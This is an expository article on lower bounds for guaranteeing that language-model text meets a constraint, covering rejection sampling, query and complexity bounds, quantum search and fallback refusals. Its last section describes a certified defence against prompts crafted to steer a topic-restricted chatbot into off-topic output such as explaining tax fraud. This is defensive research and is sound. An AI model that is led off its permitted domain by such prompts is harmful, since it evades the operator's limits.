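# Computational lower bounds on guaranteeing that generated text satisfies a constraint

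## What it means to guarantee a property of generated text

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to texts. It writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time, and the probabilities for each token depend on all the tokens before it. Software built on language models often needs the finished text to meet a condition. For example, a file must parse, a line of verse must have exactly twelve syllables, or a reply must not contain a certain phone number. A good model meets many such conditions most of the time without help. A guarantee is stronger because it requires every output to meet the condition, or all but a stated small fraction. Computer scientists have studied how many samples, how many calls to the model or how much computing time such a guarantee requires. Their results are lower bounds, which are proofs that no method of a given kind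 can provide the guarantee with fewer resources.

A lower bound applies to every possible method, including undiscovered and impractical ones, so it requires an exact definition of the task and of what a method may use.

### Texts, constraints and coin flips

Write $\pi$ for the base model, meaning the language model before anyone modifies it or adds an enforcement method. After any unfinished text, or prefix, the base model supplies a probability for each possible next token, one of which is a marker that ends the text. The probability of a whole text, as Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, set it out, is the product of these steps:

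$$\pi(x_1 \ldots x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(x_i \mid x_1 \ldots x_{i-1}).$$

It is easy to draw a text from $\pi$, by drawing each token given the ones before it until the end marker appears, and to compute the probability of one particular text. Questions about all the texts that share some property are harder, because the number of such texts usually grows exponentially with length and the product formula offers no general shortcut for summing their probabilities.

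A constraint, in the definition that *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) adopts, is simply a set of texts. Call it $C$. It might contain all texts that fit the grammar of a programming language, or all texts of exactly 200 tokens. The satisfaction probability $p = \pi(C)$ is the chance that one unconstrained output of the base model lands in $C$. The conditional distribution is what remains of $\pi$ after one throws away everything outside $C$ and rescales:

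$$\pi(x \mid C) = \frac{\pi(x)}{p} \ \text{ for } x \in C, \qquad 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

If one valid text was three times as likely as another under the base model, it is still three times as likely here.

Suppose a simple "language model" flips a fair coin three times, writes 0 or 1 for each flip, and stops. Let $C$ be the set of strings with an even number of ones. Four of the eight strings qualify (000, 011, 101 and 110), so $p = 1/2$, and the conditional distribution gives each of them probability 1/4. With $D$ flips there are $2^{D-1}$ valid strings and $p$ is still 1/2. Sampling from this conditional distribution is easy, because we can flip the first $D-1$ coins and then choose the last bit to make the count even. However, a small change to the model makes the same constraint very hard.

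### Valid, faithful, provable

The word "guarantee" covers at least three different demands, and a system can meet one of them while failing the others.

Validity requires outputs to lie in $C$. The violation rate is the probability that an output of the complete system breaks the constraint. Strict validity requires this rate to be zero, while relaxed validity allows it to be at most some small $\delta$.

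Validity alone can take very little computation to guarantee. In the coin example, a program that always prints 000 has a violation rate of zero and makes no queries to the model, even if $p$ is one in a trillion. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) likewise observe in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that a model that produces a single valid sequence satisfies the constraint trivially. So no interesting lower bound on validity alone can hold when a valid text is already known. One often is, such as an empty but well-formed file or a stock refusal, and practical systems keep such texts as fallbacks.

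Whether the constant program is useful depends on the task. In a typical case from *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), a model has to write test files that exercise as many distinct execution paths in the SQLite database engine as possible. A constant program that prints the same valid file ten thousand times tests only one path. The user wants the variety of the base model's output without the invalid files.

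Fidelity requires the system's output distribution to be close to the conditional distribution. Closeness is usually measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. The program that always prints 000 gives that string probability 1, while the conditional distribution gives it 1/4, so the distance is 3/4. With $D$ flips, the distance is $1 - 2^{-(D-1)}$, which approaches 1 as $D$ grows. High fidelity implies near-validity. The conditional distribution gives invalid outputs probability zero, so a system within total variation distance $\delta$ of it has a violation rate of at most $\delta$. The converse is false, since the constant program's output is always valid but its distribution is far from the conditional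 one.

The other common yardstick is KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities, taken over the first distribution:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, r) = \sum_x q(x) \log \frac{q(x)}{r(x)}.$$

The divergence is not symmetric. In the three-flip example, the divergence of the constant program from the conditional distribution is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. The divergence in the opposite direction is infinite, because the program never prints 011, which has positive probability under the conditional distribution.

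KL divergence also explains why the conditional distribution is the natural target. Kim and colleagues point out that, of all distributions that put their whole weight on valid texts, it is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the base model. The argument is short. On $C$ the base model's probability $\pi(x)$ equals $p \cdot \pi(x \mid C)$, so for any distribution $q$ that lives entirely on $C$,

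$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid C)) + \log \frac{1}{p}.$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, and the term before it is zero exactly when $q$ is the conditional distribution. Every strictly valid system therefore diverges from the base model by at least $\log(1/p)$. This is one bit in the coin example and about twenty bits if one output in a million is valid. The bound concerns distributions and does not by itself imply a lower bound on computation.

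Fidelity is not always worth the computation it requires. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* that someone who wants a proof of a theorem or a piece of working code needs only one good sample.

Certification concerns what people can establish about a system. Two systems may both have a violation rate of zero while only one comes with a proof. Anybody can read the program that prints 000 and see that it never fails. A retrained neural network may never fail either, but a run of 1,000 clean outputs doesn't prove it, because a network with a true violation rate of one in 10,000 would produce such a run about nine times in ten.

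Some methods satisfy all three demands. For example, we can draw texts from the base model until a reliable checker accepts one. Every output is then valid, the output distribution is exactly the conditional one, and the proof is a few lines long. This takes $1/p$ draws on average, which is two for the coins but far too many when $p$ is tiny.

A nontrivial lower bound has to rule out the constant program, which always prints the same valid text. One way is to require fidelity to the base model. Another is to choose a constraint for which no valid text is known. Botta and colleagues require less than fidelity. The output must lie in $C$ and have nonzero probability under the base model, but the method does not have to preserve the model's relative probabilities. If no such text exists, the method must report failure.

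### What a method may see

The amount of work a job takes also depends on which queries a method can use. Researchers measure this work by counting queries, which are calls to the model or to a checker, and different papers allow different kinds. The table lists the main kinds, with the answer each would return in the three-flip example.

| Access | What a method gets | Three fair flips, even number of ones |
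|---|---|---|
| Whole samples | A complete text drawn from $\pi$ | Any of the eight strings, equally likely |
| Next-token probabilities | The odds of every token after a prefix of the method's choice | 1/2 and 1/2 after any prefix shorter than three |
| Weights | The full description of the model | "Flip three fair coins, then stop" |
| Outcome checker | Whether a finished text is in $C$ | Yes for 101, no for 100 |
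| Prefix checker | Whether some continuation of a prefix is in $C$ | Yes for any prefix shorter than three |
| Value function | The chance that the base model, continuing from a prefix, ends in $C$ | 1/2 for any prefix shorter than three |

Botta and colleagues use a slightly weaker version of next-token access, in which a call returns one sampled token rather than the list of probabilities.

Checking prefixes instead of only finished strings can greatly reduce the number of model calls. Suppose the model flips $D$ fair coins and the only valid text is a row of $D$ zeros. A method that draws whole strings and consults an outcome checker needs $2^D$ attempts on average, each using $D$ token calls. With a prefix checker, it can discard a 1 as soon as it appears and redraw only that token, which takes an average of two draws per position, or $2D$ in all. For $D = 20$, the totals are about 21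 million calls and 40 calls. Botta and colleagues use this example to compare two sampling procedures. It does not bound every method, since a method that knows the constraint can output the zeros directly.

### Bounds that count queries

A query bound counts a method's calls to the model and ignores the computation between them. Such bounds hold unconditionally because they rest on the limited information each call returns, so a faster computer or a new algorithm would not weaken them. They do require that the method not know the model's behaviour in advance.

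Botta and colleagues build one from the coin example. The constraint is again "an even number of ones" in a string of length $D$. The model contains a secret string $\hat{s}$ of length $D-1$. Its first $D-1$ tokens are fair coin flips. Its last token is deterministic. After the secret string, the model writes the bit that makes the number of ones even, and after any other string it writes the bit that makes the number odd. The model can therefore produce $2^{D-1}$ different texts, and exactly one of them is valid. The method has all of this information except $\hat{s}$.

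After a prefix shorter than $D-1$, the answer to a query is a fair coin flip, whatever the secret is. Querying a wrong string of length $D-1$ rules out only that string, so the method is searching $2^{D-1}$ possible secrets one at a time. Printing all zeros does not avoid this search, because the model gives that text probability zero unless the secret happens to be all zeros.

The proof must also cover methods that search in random order. By Yao's principle, the expected number of calls any randomised algorithm makes on its worst input is at least the average number the best deterministic algorithm makes on inputs drawn from any fixed distribution. It is therefore enough to find one distribution on which every deterministic algorithm needs many calls on average. Here, the input is a secret chosen uniformly at random. Botta and colleagues state the resulting bound as $2^{D-1}$ expected calls.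 That looks too high by a factor of about two, since a search through $N$ equally likely places succeeds after $(N+1)/2$ tries on average, but the growth is still exponential. At $D = 40$ the corrected figure is roughly 275 billion calls.

Seeing next-token probabilities instead of sampled tokens would not break this bound, because the probabilities are either an uninformative half and half or a certainty that one sample would reveal. A prefix checker would not break it either, which is a little surprising because the paper presents the result as hardness in the absence of a verifier. As Botta and colleagues define it, the checker reports whether a prefix can be completed to a string with an even number of ones. Every prefix shorter than $D$ can, whether or not the model is able to write the completion. A value function depends on what the model can write, and it breaks the bound. Its value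 is zero as soon as a prefix departs from the secret, so a method can read off $\hat{s}$ bit by bit in $D-1$ queries. The weights might reveal the secret at once, if they contain it in legible form.

The bound depends heavily on treating the model as a black box. Botta and colleagues think the obstruction is plausible in practice because language models often behave unpredictably on long, unlikely strings. That seems fair, though nobody has shown that valid outputs are as hard to find in real models as in this one.

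### Bounds that count time

A method that has the full description of the model can compute every probability itself, so counting queries becomes pointless. The resource left to measure is computing time, and the known lower bounds on it mostly rest on unproved assumptions.

The central assumption is P ≠ NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. P = NP would mean that "everything efficiently verifiable is efficiently computable" (*Respect the P v NP Problem*, 2026). A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. If P ≠ NP, no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

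Botta and colleagues give an example with a simple model that generates a string of $D$ bits by flipping fair coins, so its distribution is fully known. Each position has a whole-number weight, and a string is valid if the weights at the positions of its ones add up to exactly a target $c$. Checking a string only requires adding up these weights, but finding a valid one is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Guaranteeing validity is hard here even without requiring fidelity, because no valid string is known in advance.

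A #P-hard (read "sharp-P-hard") problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP, such as counting how many ways of setting the variables of a logical formula to true or false make the formula true. Counting solutions is at least as hard as finding out whether one exists, since the count shows whether it is zero. Computing $p$ involves counting because, with $D$ fair coins, $p$ is the number of valid strings divided by $2^D$. Pachet and Roy prove that computing $p$ exactly can be #P-hard even when the only constraint is that the text have a certain length. A rough estimate of $p$ only requires drawing samples and counting the valid ones.

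Both labels describe the worst case, which means that, given the assumption, no fast algorithm handles every instance, but one may still handle nearly all the instances people care about. If the weights in the knapsack example are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the problem is trivial because the binary digits of $c$ give the string. An average-case bound concerns the typical difficulty of instances drawn from a stated distribution, and worst-case hardness does not imply one. The secret-string bound is an average-case result, but over a family of models designed to be difficult.

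These lower bounds depend on assumptions such as P ≠ NP, which is still unproved. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in it at 96% in late November 2026. A stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, held that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula built from three-part clauses can be made true, takes time exponential in the number of variables $n$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it in October with an algorithm that also counts the solutions, and OpenAI announced its own refutation. Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis are therefore no longer supported. NP-hardness results still stand, because they exclude only polynomial time, and an algorithm can be faster than exponential but slower than any polynomial. The new algorithms will not speed up constrained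 generators soon either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in the memory of any computer.

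## Rejection sampling and the cost of rare valid outputs

The simplest way to enforce a constraint is to draw texts until one of them meets it. This is rejection sampling, which Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, trace back to John von Neumann in 1951. It needs only whole samples and an outcome checker:

1. Draw a complete text $x$ from the base model $\pi$.
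2. Ask the checker whether $x$ is in $C$.
3. If it is, output $x$. If not, discard it and go back to step 1.

Suppose that the checker never makes a mistake, since a faulty checker or a learned score in its place would change the analysis. Then every output is valid, and valid texts keep their relative probabilities under the model. The method outputs a particular valid text $x$ on round $k$ if the first $k-1$ draws all fail and the next draw is $x$, which has probability $(1-p)^{k-1}\pi(x)$. Summing over all rounds gives $\pi(x)/p$, the model's probability of $x$ given that the text is valid. The method therefore samples from the conditional distribution without knowing $p$ or computing the probability of any text.

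### How many draws it takes

Let $E$ be the expected number of draws. Rejection sampling always makes one draw, and with probability $1-p$ that draw fails and sampling starts over. So $E = 1 + (1-p)E$, which gives $E = 1/p$.

Individual runs vary a lot around this average. When one output in a thousand is valid, the average is 1,000 draws. Half of all runs finish within 693, but 37% need more than 1,000. Someone who has to set a budget in advance therefore needs a different formula. The chance that $N$ draws all fail is $(1-p)^N$, and this is at most $\delta$ when

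$$N \;\ge\; \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{-\ln(1-p)}.$$

For $p = 0.001$ and $\delta$ equal to one in a million, the numerator is 13.8155 and the denominator is 0.0010005, so the sampler needs 13,809 draws. When $p$ is small, the denominator is almost equal to $p$, so the formula is close to $\frac{1}{p}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$. Lowering $\delta$ from one in a million to one in a trillion therefore only doubles the number of draws, while a constraint that is satisfied one-tenth as often needs about ten times as many. The draws are independent, so a large cluster can make them all at once, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation.

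Kim and colleagues measured $p$ for two constraints that sound easy to satisfy. When Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, wrote 30-token texts, about 0.23% of them, or one in 435, contained the required string "amazing". Rejection sampling therefore generates about 13,000 tokens for each 30-token text it outputs, and reducing the failure rate to one in a million would require allowing up to 6,000 draws. In their other test, a version of the older model GPT-2 continued stories with gloomy openings, and one story in 200 met the requirement that its last sentence score above 0.98 on an automatic measure of positive sentiment.

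If $p$ is zero, the loop never ends. No number of failed draws proves that $p$ is zero, since a very small $p$ could produce the same failures. Rejection sampling therefore cannot solve the task that Botta and colleagues define, which requires a method to report failure when no valid text is possible.

### No selection rule needs fewer draws

Consider any method that draws $N$ texts from $\pi$ and must output one of them. It may study the texts for as long as it likes, with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the model. It still cannot output a valid text unless it has drawn one, so

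$$\Pr[\text{valid output}] \;\le\; 1-(1-p)^N \;\le\; Np.$$

The middle expression is the success rate of rejection sampling with a budget of $N$ draws. No rule for selecting among those draws can exceed it. The looser bound $Np$ is easier to use. With $p = 0.001$, for instance, 100 draws give at most a 10% chance of success.

A method might also decide when to stop as it goes along. Let $K$ be the number of draws it makes, which varies from run to run. The decision to draw again can depend only on the earlier draws, so each new draw is valid with probability $p$ regardless of them. By Wald's identity, the expected number of valid texts among the $K$ draws is therefore $p \cdot \mathbb{E}[K]$. A method whose output is always valid must draw at least one valid text on every run, so $p \cdot \mathbb{E}[K] \ge 1$, and the average number of draws is at least $1/p$.

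This argument uses only validity, but fidelity requires no additional draws. *Some Notes on the Sample Complexity of Approximate Channel Simulation* (Flamich and Wells, 2024) cites a lower bound by Goc and Flamich for methods that select among draws and reproduce a target distribution exactly. Under mild assumptions, the average number of draws such a method examines is at least the largest ratio of the target's probability for a text to the base model's. For the conditional distribution, this ratio is $1/p$ on every valid text, so the bound is again $1/p$, and rejection sampling achieves it.

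### Methods that may guess

This bound does not apply to a program that always prints one known valid text, because the program does not have to return something it has drawn. A bound that covers methods that may guess has to assume that the valid set is hidden from them.

Suppose the base model $\pi$ chooses uniformly among $M$ texts, and an adversary secretly picks $pM$ of them at random to be the valid ones. The method is given a complete description of $\pi$ and can write any text, but it can get information about the constraint $C$ only by submitting texts to the outcome checker. As long as every answer is "no", a deterministic method submits a fixed sequence of texts, and after $N$ checks it outputs the next text in the sequence. Each text in the sequence is valid with probability $p$, so the method succeeds with probability at most $(N+1)p$. The same bound holds for randomised methods,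 because running one is equivalent to choosing a deterministic method at random. With $p = 0.001$, a 50% chance of success requires at least 499 checks.

A method that never tries the same text twice is a little faster than rejection sampling, which can draw the same invalid text repeatedly. If only one of the $M$ texts is valid, on average a systematic search takes $(M+1)/2$ checks and rejection sampling takes $M$.

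This bound counts calls to the checker, while the earlier one counts draws from the model. It also applies only when the constraint is hidden. The rules of a programming language, for example, are public, so a method can use them to write a valid program directly. A bound for a public constraint requires hiding something in the model instead, as Botta and colleagues do with their secret string.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) prove a bound of this kind on the number of draws in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* In their setting, an algorithm tries to improve a language model by querying a reward, such as a proof checker's verdict. The algorithm can access the model only by drawing samples from the base model or from a family of reweighted versions of it, each specified by $d$ numbers. One hidden response earns a high reward. The target distribution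 maximizes the expected reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the base model. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio, over all responses, of the target's probability to the base model's.

Foster and colleagues show that the algorithm must either query the reward at least one-eighth as many times as there are possible responses, or make a number of draws of the order of

$$\min\left\{\text{coverage coefficient},\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; e^{\beta^2 d/2}\right\}.$$

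An algorithm can thus guess large numbers of responses, search for a reweighted model that favours the hidden response, or sample from the base model until the response appears. The $e^{1/(2\beta)}$ term appears because a strong penalty keeps the target close to the base model, which limits how large the coverage coefficient can be. If the reward is 1 for valid texts and 0 for others, the coefficient approaches $1/p$ as the penalty shrinks. The theorem concerns a worst case within a simple mathematical family of models. It shows that a problem in this family can require a lot of computation but little feedback, because other algorithms need few reward queries even when the coverage coefficient is huge.

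### Quantum search

A quantum computer could use amplitude amplification, a generalisation of Grover's search algorithm, to reduce the number of runs from about $1/p$ to about $1/\sqrt{p}$. The technique starts with a quantum circuit that prepares a superposition of all the texts the model might write. Probabilities are the squared magnitudes of amplitudes, so the valid texts, which have total probability $p$, begin with a combined amplitude of $\sqrt{p}$.

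We can picture the state as an arrow that starts at a small angle $\theta$ to the "invalid" axis, where $\sin\theta = \sqrt{p}$. Each round applies two reflections, which together turn the arrow by $2\theta$ towards the "valid" axis. For $p = 0.001$, the starting angle is 1.8 degrees. After 24 rounds it is almost 89 degrees, and a measurement gives a valid text more than 99.9% of the time. This takes 49 runs of the sampling circuit, some of them backwards, while ordinary sampling takes an average of 1,000 draws. *Quantum Amplitude Amplification and Estimation* proves that on the order of $1/\sqrt{p}$ runs are enough even when $p$ is unknown.

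No quantum algorithm can do better than this on unstructured search, where the only way to learn about a candidate is by querying a black box that reports whether it is a solution. Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues proved in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (1996) that finding a solution among $2^n$ candidates takes time of order $2^{n/2}$ when the black box is random. *Exact quantum lower bound for Grover's problem* (2008) proves the sharper result that, for a given success probability, no algorithm can save even a constant number of queries over Grover's.

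The speed-up is also far from practical use. A quantum computer would have to run the entire language model as a reversible circuit, because amplitude amplification doesn't work on samples drawn by an ordinary computer. The textbook *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025) cautions that Grover's algorithm may not bring a practical advantage in search any time soon.

### Draws and distance from the base model

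The natural logarithm of the $1/p$ bound, $\ln(1/p)$, is the KL divergence of the conditional distribution from the base model, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). No other distribution on $C$ is as close to the base model. The divergence is 6.9 nats when one output in a thousand is valid, and 6.1 nats for the "amazing" constraint.

If a method returns one of $N$ draws from the base model $\pi$, its output falls in any given set $A$ of texts with probability at most $N\pi(A)$. Block and Polyanskiy show this by adding up the probabilities for each draw. The method can therefore multiply the probability of a text by at most $N$, so the KL divergence of its output distribution from $\pi$ is at most $\ln N$. This means the number of draws needed grows exponentially with the divergence. A thousand draws allow at most 6.9 nats, and doubling that requires a million draws.

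### When the target is a soft reweighting

Some requirements are matters of degree. A user might want polite replies to become more likely, in proportion to some score, without ruling out any reply. The target is then a distribution $\nu(x)$ proportional to $\pi(x)\,w(x)$, where $w(x)$ is a nonnegative weight. A hard constraint is the special case in which the weight is 1 on $C$ and 0 elsewhere.

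Rejection sampling still works if the ratio $r(x) = \nu(x)/\pi(x)$ never exceeds some known number $M$. The method accepts each draw $x$ with probability $r(x)/M$ and needs $M$ draws on average to accept one. Because $M$ must be at least as large as the largest ratio, a few texts that are very rare under $\pi$ and much more common under $\nu$ can make it enormous or infinite.

Block and Polyanskiy ask how close a method can get to $\nu$ if it makes $n$ draws and returns one of them. They measure the gap between $\nu$ and $\pi$ by an f-divergence,

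$$D = \sum_x \pi(x)\, f(r(x)),$$

where $f$ is a convex function that is zero and flat at 1. Different choices of $f$ give different divergences, and a steeper $f$ gives more weight to extreme ratios. Their theorem is that, over all pairs of distributions with divergence at most $D$, the best total variation distance a method can guarantee is of order $D/f'(n)$, up to logarithmic factors.

A modified rejection sampler achieves this. It ignores every text whose ratio is above a cap $M$, samples from the rest by rejection, and outputs an arbitrary draw if all $n$ draws are rejected. Ignoring those texts adds an error of at most $2D/f'(M/2)$, and the chance that all $n$ draws are rejected is roughly $e^{-n/M}$. Setting $M$ somewhat below $n$ keeps both small.

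The lower bound uses a set $A$ that has probability $\varepsilon/n$ under the base model and $2\varepsilon$ under the target. An output chosen from $n$ draws is in $A$ with probability at most $n \cdot \varepsilon/n = \varepsilon$, so its distribution is at least $\varepsilon$ away from the target in total variation. Block and Polyanskiy calculate how small the divergence between such a base model and target can be.

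| Divergence | $f(r)$ | $f'(n)$ | Draws needed for distance $\varepsilon$ in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square, $\chi^2$ | $(r-1)^2$ | $2(n-1)$ | Of order $\chi^2/\varepsilon$ |
| KL | $r\ln r - r + 1$ | $\ln n$ | Exponential in $\mathrm{KL}/\varepsilon$ |

For a chi-square divergence of 10 and a permitted distance of 0.01, about 21,400 draws are enough by Block and Polyanskiy's formula, and about 3,800 by a tighter version from Flamich and Wells. For a lower bound, suppose $A$ has probability 0.00004 under the base model and 0.02 under the target. The chi-square divergence of this pair is just under 10, and 250 draws cannot bring the distance below 0.01.

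A bound on KL divergence is much less useful, because KL divergence depends only on the logarithm of the ratio and can stay small even when a few texts have very large ratios. With a divergence of 1 nat and a permitted distance of 0.1, the scale is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 draws. Halving the distance to 0.05 squares this, to about 485 million. The theorem does not fix the constant in the exponent, so these figures only indicate the growth. If we know only the total variation distance between $\nu$ and $\pi$, no number of draws is sure to be enough, because the target may include texts that the base model never produces.

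For a hard constraint, the theorem gives a weaker bound than the elementary calculation. With $p = 0.001$, the chi-square divergence is $1/p - 1 = 999$, and for an error of one in a million the general bound is on the order of a billion draws, while ordinary rejection sampling needs 13,809. The theorem covers the worst target with a given divergence, and the conditional distribution is far from the worst because the ratio of its probability to the model's is the same on every valid text.

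The theorem is useful for soft targets because a small error can save most of the work. Flamich and Wells make this precise for individual targets. They show that any selection method within distance $\varepsilon$ of $\nu$ must examine at least $h$ draws on average, where $h$ solves

$$\sum_x \max\big(0,\; \nu(x) - h\,\pi(x)\big) = \varepsilon,$$

and that a capped form of rejection sampling achieves this average. For a hard constraint the left side is $1 - hp$, so $h = (1-\varepsilon)/p$. Accepting an error of 1% saves only 1% of the draws.

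Suppose a soft target gives probability 0.001 to a group of texts that the base model produces once in a trillion outputs, and no other text has a ratio above 5. Exact sampling takes at least a billion draws on average, because the ratio for the rare group is a billion. If we accept a distance of 0.001, we can ignore the rare group and need at most about five draws on average.

A soft target requires more information than a hard constraint, for which a yes or no from the checker is enough. The capped sampler needs the ratio $r(x)$, including the constant that makes the target's probabilities add up to one, and it needs the divergence to choose the cap. Flamich and Wells describe an alternative based on A* sampling that can run on the raw weights, without that constant, but determining how many draws are enough still requires the divergence. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and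 colleagues, 2025) applies approximate rejection sampling to language models whose targets come from learned scores.

### Rejecting tokens instead of texts

All these methods accept or reject whole texts. Tokenwise rejection instead uses a prefix checker to reject single tokens as they appear. In the coin example of Botta and colleagues, the only valid text is a string of $D$ zeros, so $p = 2^{-D}$. Tokenwise rejection lowers the average number of model calls in this example from $2^D \cdot D$ to $2D$.

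Suppose that, after any acceptable prefix, the next token is acceptable with probability $a$. A text of $D$ tokens is then valid with probability $a^D$, so whole-text rejection needs $(1/a)^D$ texts on average. Tokenwise rejection needs only $D/a$ tokens on average, because the expected numbers of attempts at each position add instead of multiplying. With $a = 0.99$ and $D = 1{,}000$, whole-text rejection generates about 23 million tokens on average and tokenwise rejection about 1,010.

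Tokenwise rejection is consistent with the lower bounds because it does not meet their assumptions. The selection bound covers methods that return one of the complete texts they have drawn, but tokenwise rejection assembles its output from pieces of many attempts. The hidden-set bound assumes that a method can ask only about finished texts, so each "no" rules out just one candidate. A "no" from a prefix checker rules out every text that begins with that prefix, which in the coin example is half of the remaining candidates. The $1/p$ bound therefore applies to methods that work only with whole texts, not to methods that can check prefixes.

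How much a prefix checker helps depends on how early it can detect a mistake. In the secret-string model, it cannot detect one before the last token. Tokenwise rejection will almost certainly write a wrong string of $D-1$ bits and then redraw the last bit forever, because the model always writes the invalid bit there. Whole-text rejection is exponentially slow on this model, but it eventually finishes. For some constraints, supplying the prefix checker is itself a hard computational problem.

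## Fallback answers and weaker guarantees

Because rejection sampling has no limit on its running time, practical systems stop after at most $N$ draws. They output the first valid text or, if all $N$ draws fail, a fallback chosen in advance.

The fallback can be a stored valid text or a refusal. With an exact checker, the violation rate is zero if the fallback counts as acceptable output. A refusal satisfies a ban on phone numbers, for example, but not a requirement that the output parse as a program, so software that expects a program must handle refusals separately. The $1/p$ bound does not apply, because it covers only methods that always output a valid text they have drawn.

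### How often the fallback appears

All $N$ draws fail with probability $f = (1-p)^N$, the fallback rate. Otherwise the output follows the conditional distribution exactly, as in ordinary rejection sampling, so all the error comes from the fallback. If the fallback is a refusal, the total variation distance from the conditional distribution is exactly $f$, because a refusal has probability zero under that distribution. If the fallback is a stored valid text $s$, the distance is slightly smaller, $f\,(1-\pi(s \mid C))$, because ordinary draws can also produce $s$.

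| $p$ | $N$ | Average draws | Fallback rate, and distance with a refusal | Distance with a stored text that has conditional probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.00098 | 0.00088 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 2.0 | about $10^{-301}$ | about $10^{-301}$ |
| 0.01 | 10 | 9.6 | 0.904 | 0.814 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.000043 | 0.000039 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 10.0 | 0.999 | 0.899 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 952 | 0.905 | 0.814 |

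The violation rate is zero in every row, but in the last row the system makes 952 draws on average and still finds no valid text nine times in ten. A better rule for choosing among the draws would not help, because no selection rule produces a valid text with probability above $1-f$. With a refusal as the fallback, the distance is therefore always at least $f$.

In practice, $p$ varies between prompts, and its average predicts the fallback rate poorly. Suppose half of all prompts have $p = 0.5$ and half have $p = 0.0001$. The average is about 0.25, and if every prompt had that value, the fallback rate after ten draws would be 5.6%. The actual rate is 50%, and nearly all the fallbacks occur on prompts with $p = 0.0001$. Even 1,000 draws only lower the rate to 45%.

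Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) use the same average as a feasibility test in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*. In their question-answering setting, a program draws $K$ answers and returns some of them. If all $K$ are wrong, no selection rule can return a right one, so the error rate is at least the share of questions on which this happens. They estimate that share from $n$ questions with known answers, dividing the number of complete failures by $n+1$. With 12 failures in 99 questions, the estimated minimum error rate is 12%.

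Limiting the number of attempts and refusing when they run out can also work without a checker if several models are available. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a method for $k$ models, of which at least $s$ are safe, that favours texts on which the models agree. Each round yields an output with probability $Z$, which is the average of the $s$ smallest of the $k$ models' probabilities for each text, summed over all texts. The method abstains after $R$ rounds without an output, so its abstention rate is $(1-Z)^R$. If two safe models out of three overlap by at least 0.2, this rate is at most $0.9^R$. However, the overlap between ordinary language models can shrink exponentially with the length of the text, which can make abstention more frequent, and the paper calls a system that always abstains "safe but useless".

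Setting a budget and returning a fallback when it runs out sacrifices fidelity and, on hard prompts, leaves the user without a useful answer. This is a good trade when a refusal does little harm, as in a code editor that can offer no suggestion, but a bad one for someone who needs answers to the prompts on which the model rarely produces a valid text.

### Keeping a chatbot on its topic

Many conditions have no exact checker. For example, no program can reliably decide whether a reply belongs to medicine, and users may write prompts designed to make a medical chatbot explain tax fraud. For such cases, *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) proves a weaker guarantee, called domain certification, that holds for every possible prompt.

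The method needs a second, much smaller language model, the guide $G$, which they train only on text from the permitted domain. The guide assigns a probability to a reply without seeing the prompt, so no prompt can change the probability of a given reply. For a prompt $x$, the system draws a reply $y$ of $n$ tokens from the base model and accepts it if

$$\log_2 \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \;\le\; k\,n,$$

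where the operator chooses the threshold $k$. It makes up to $T$ attempts and then refuses. The probability $M(y \mid x)$ that the complete system outputs $y$ then satisfies, for every prompt,

$$M(y \mid x) \;\le\; T \cdot 2^{kn} \cdot G(y).$$

The proof has two cases. If the ratio is above the threshold, the system never outputs $y$. Otherwise, the base model writes $y$ with probability at most $2^{kn}G(y)$ on each of at most $T$ attempts, so the system outputs $y$ with probability at most $T \cdot 2^{kn}G(y)$.

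A numerical example from the paper shows how this limits an attacker. The base model gives every token of a ten-token reply probability 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 if the reply is on topic and 0.01 if not. With $k = 2$, the system allows a base-to-guide ratio of up to 4 per token, so it accepts the on-topic reply (ratio 2) and rejects the off-topic one (ratio 10). The attacker can get the off-topic reply accepted only with a prompt that makes the base model *less* likely to write it. Even with such a prompt, the reply appears with probability at most $0.04^{10}$ per attempt, or about one in $10^{14}$.

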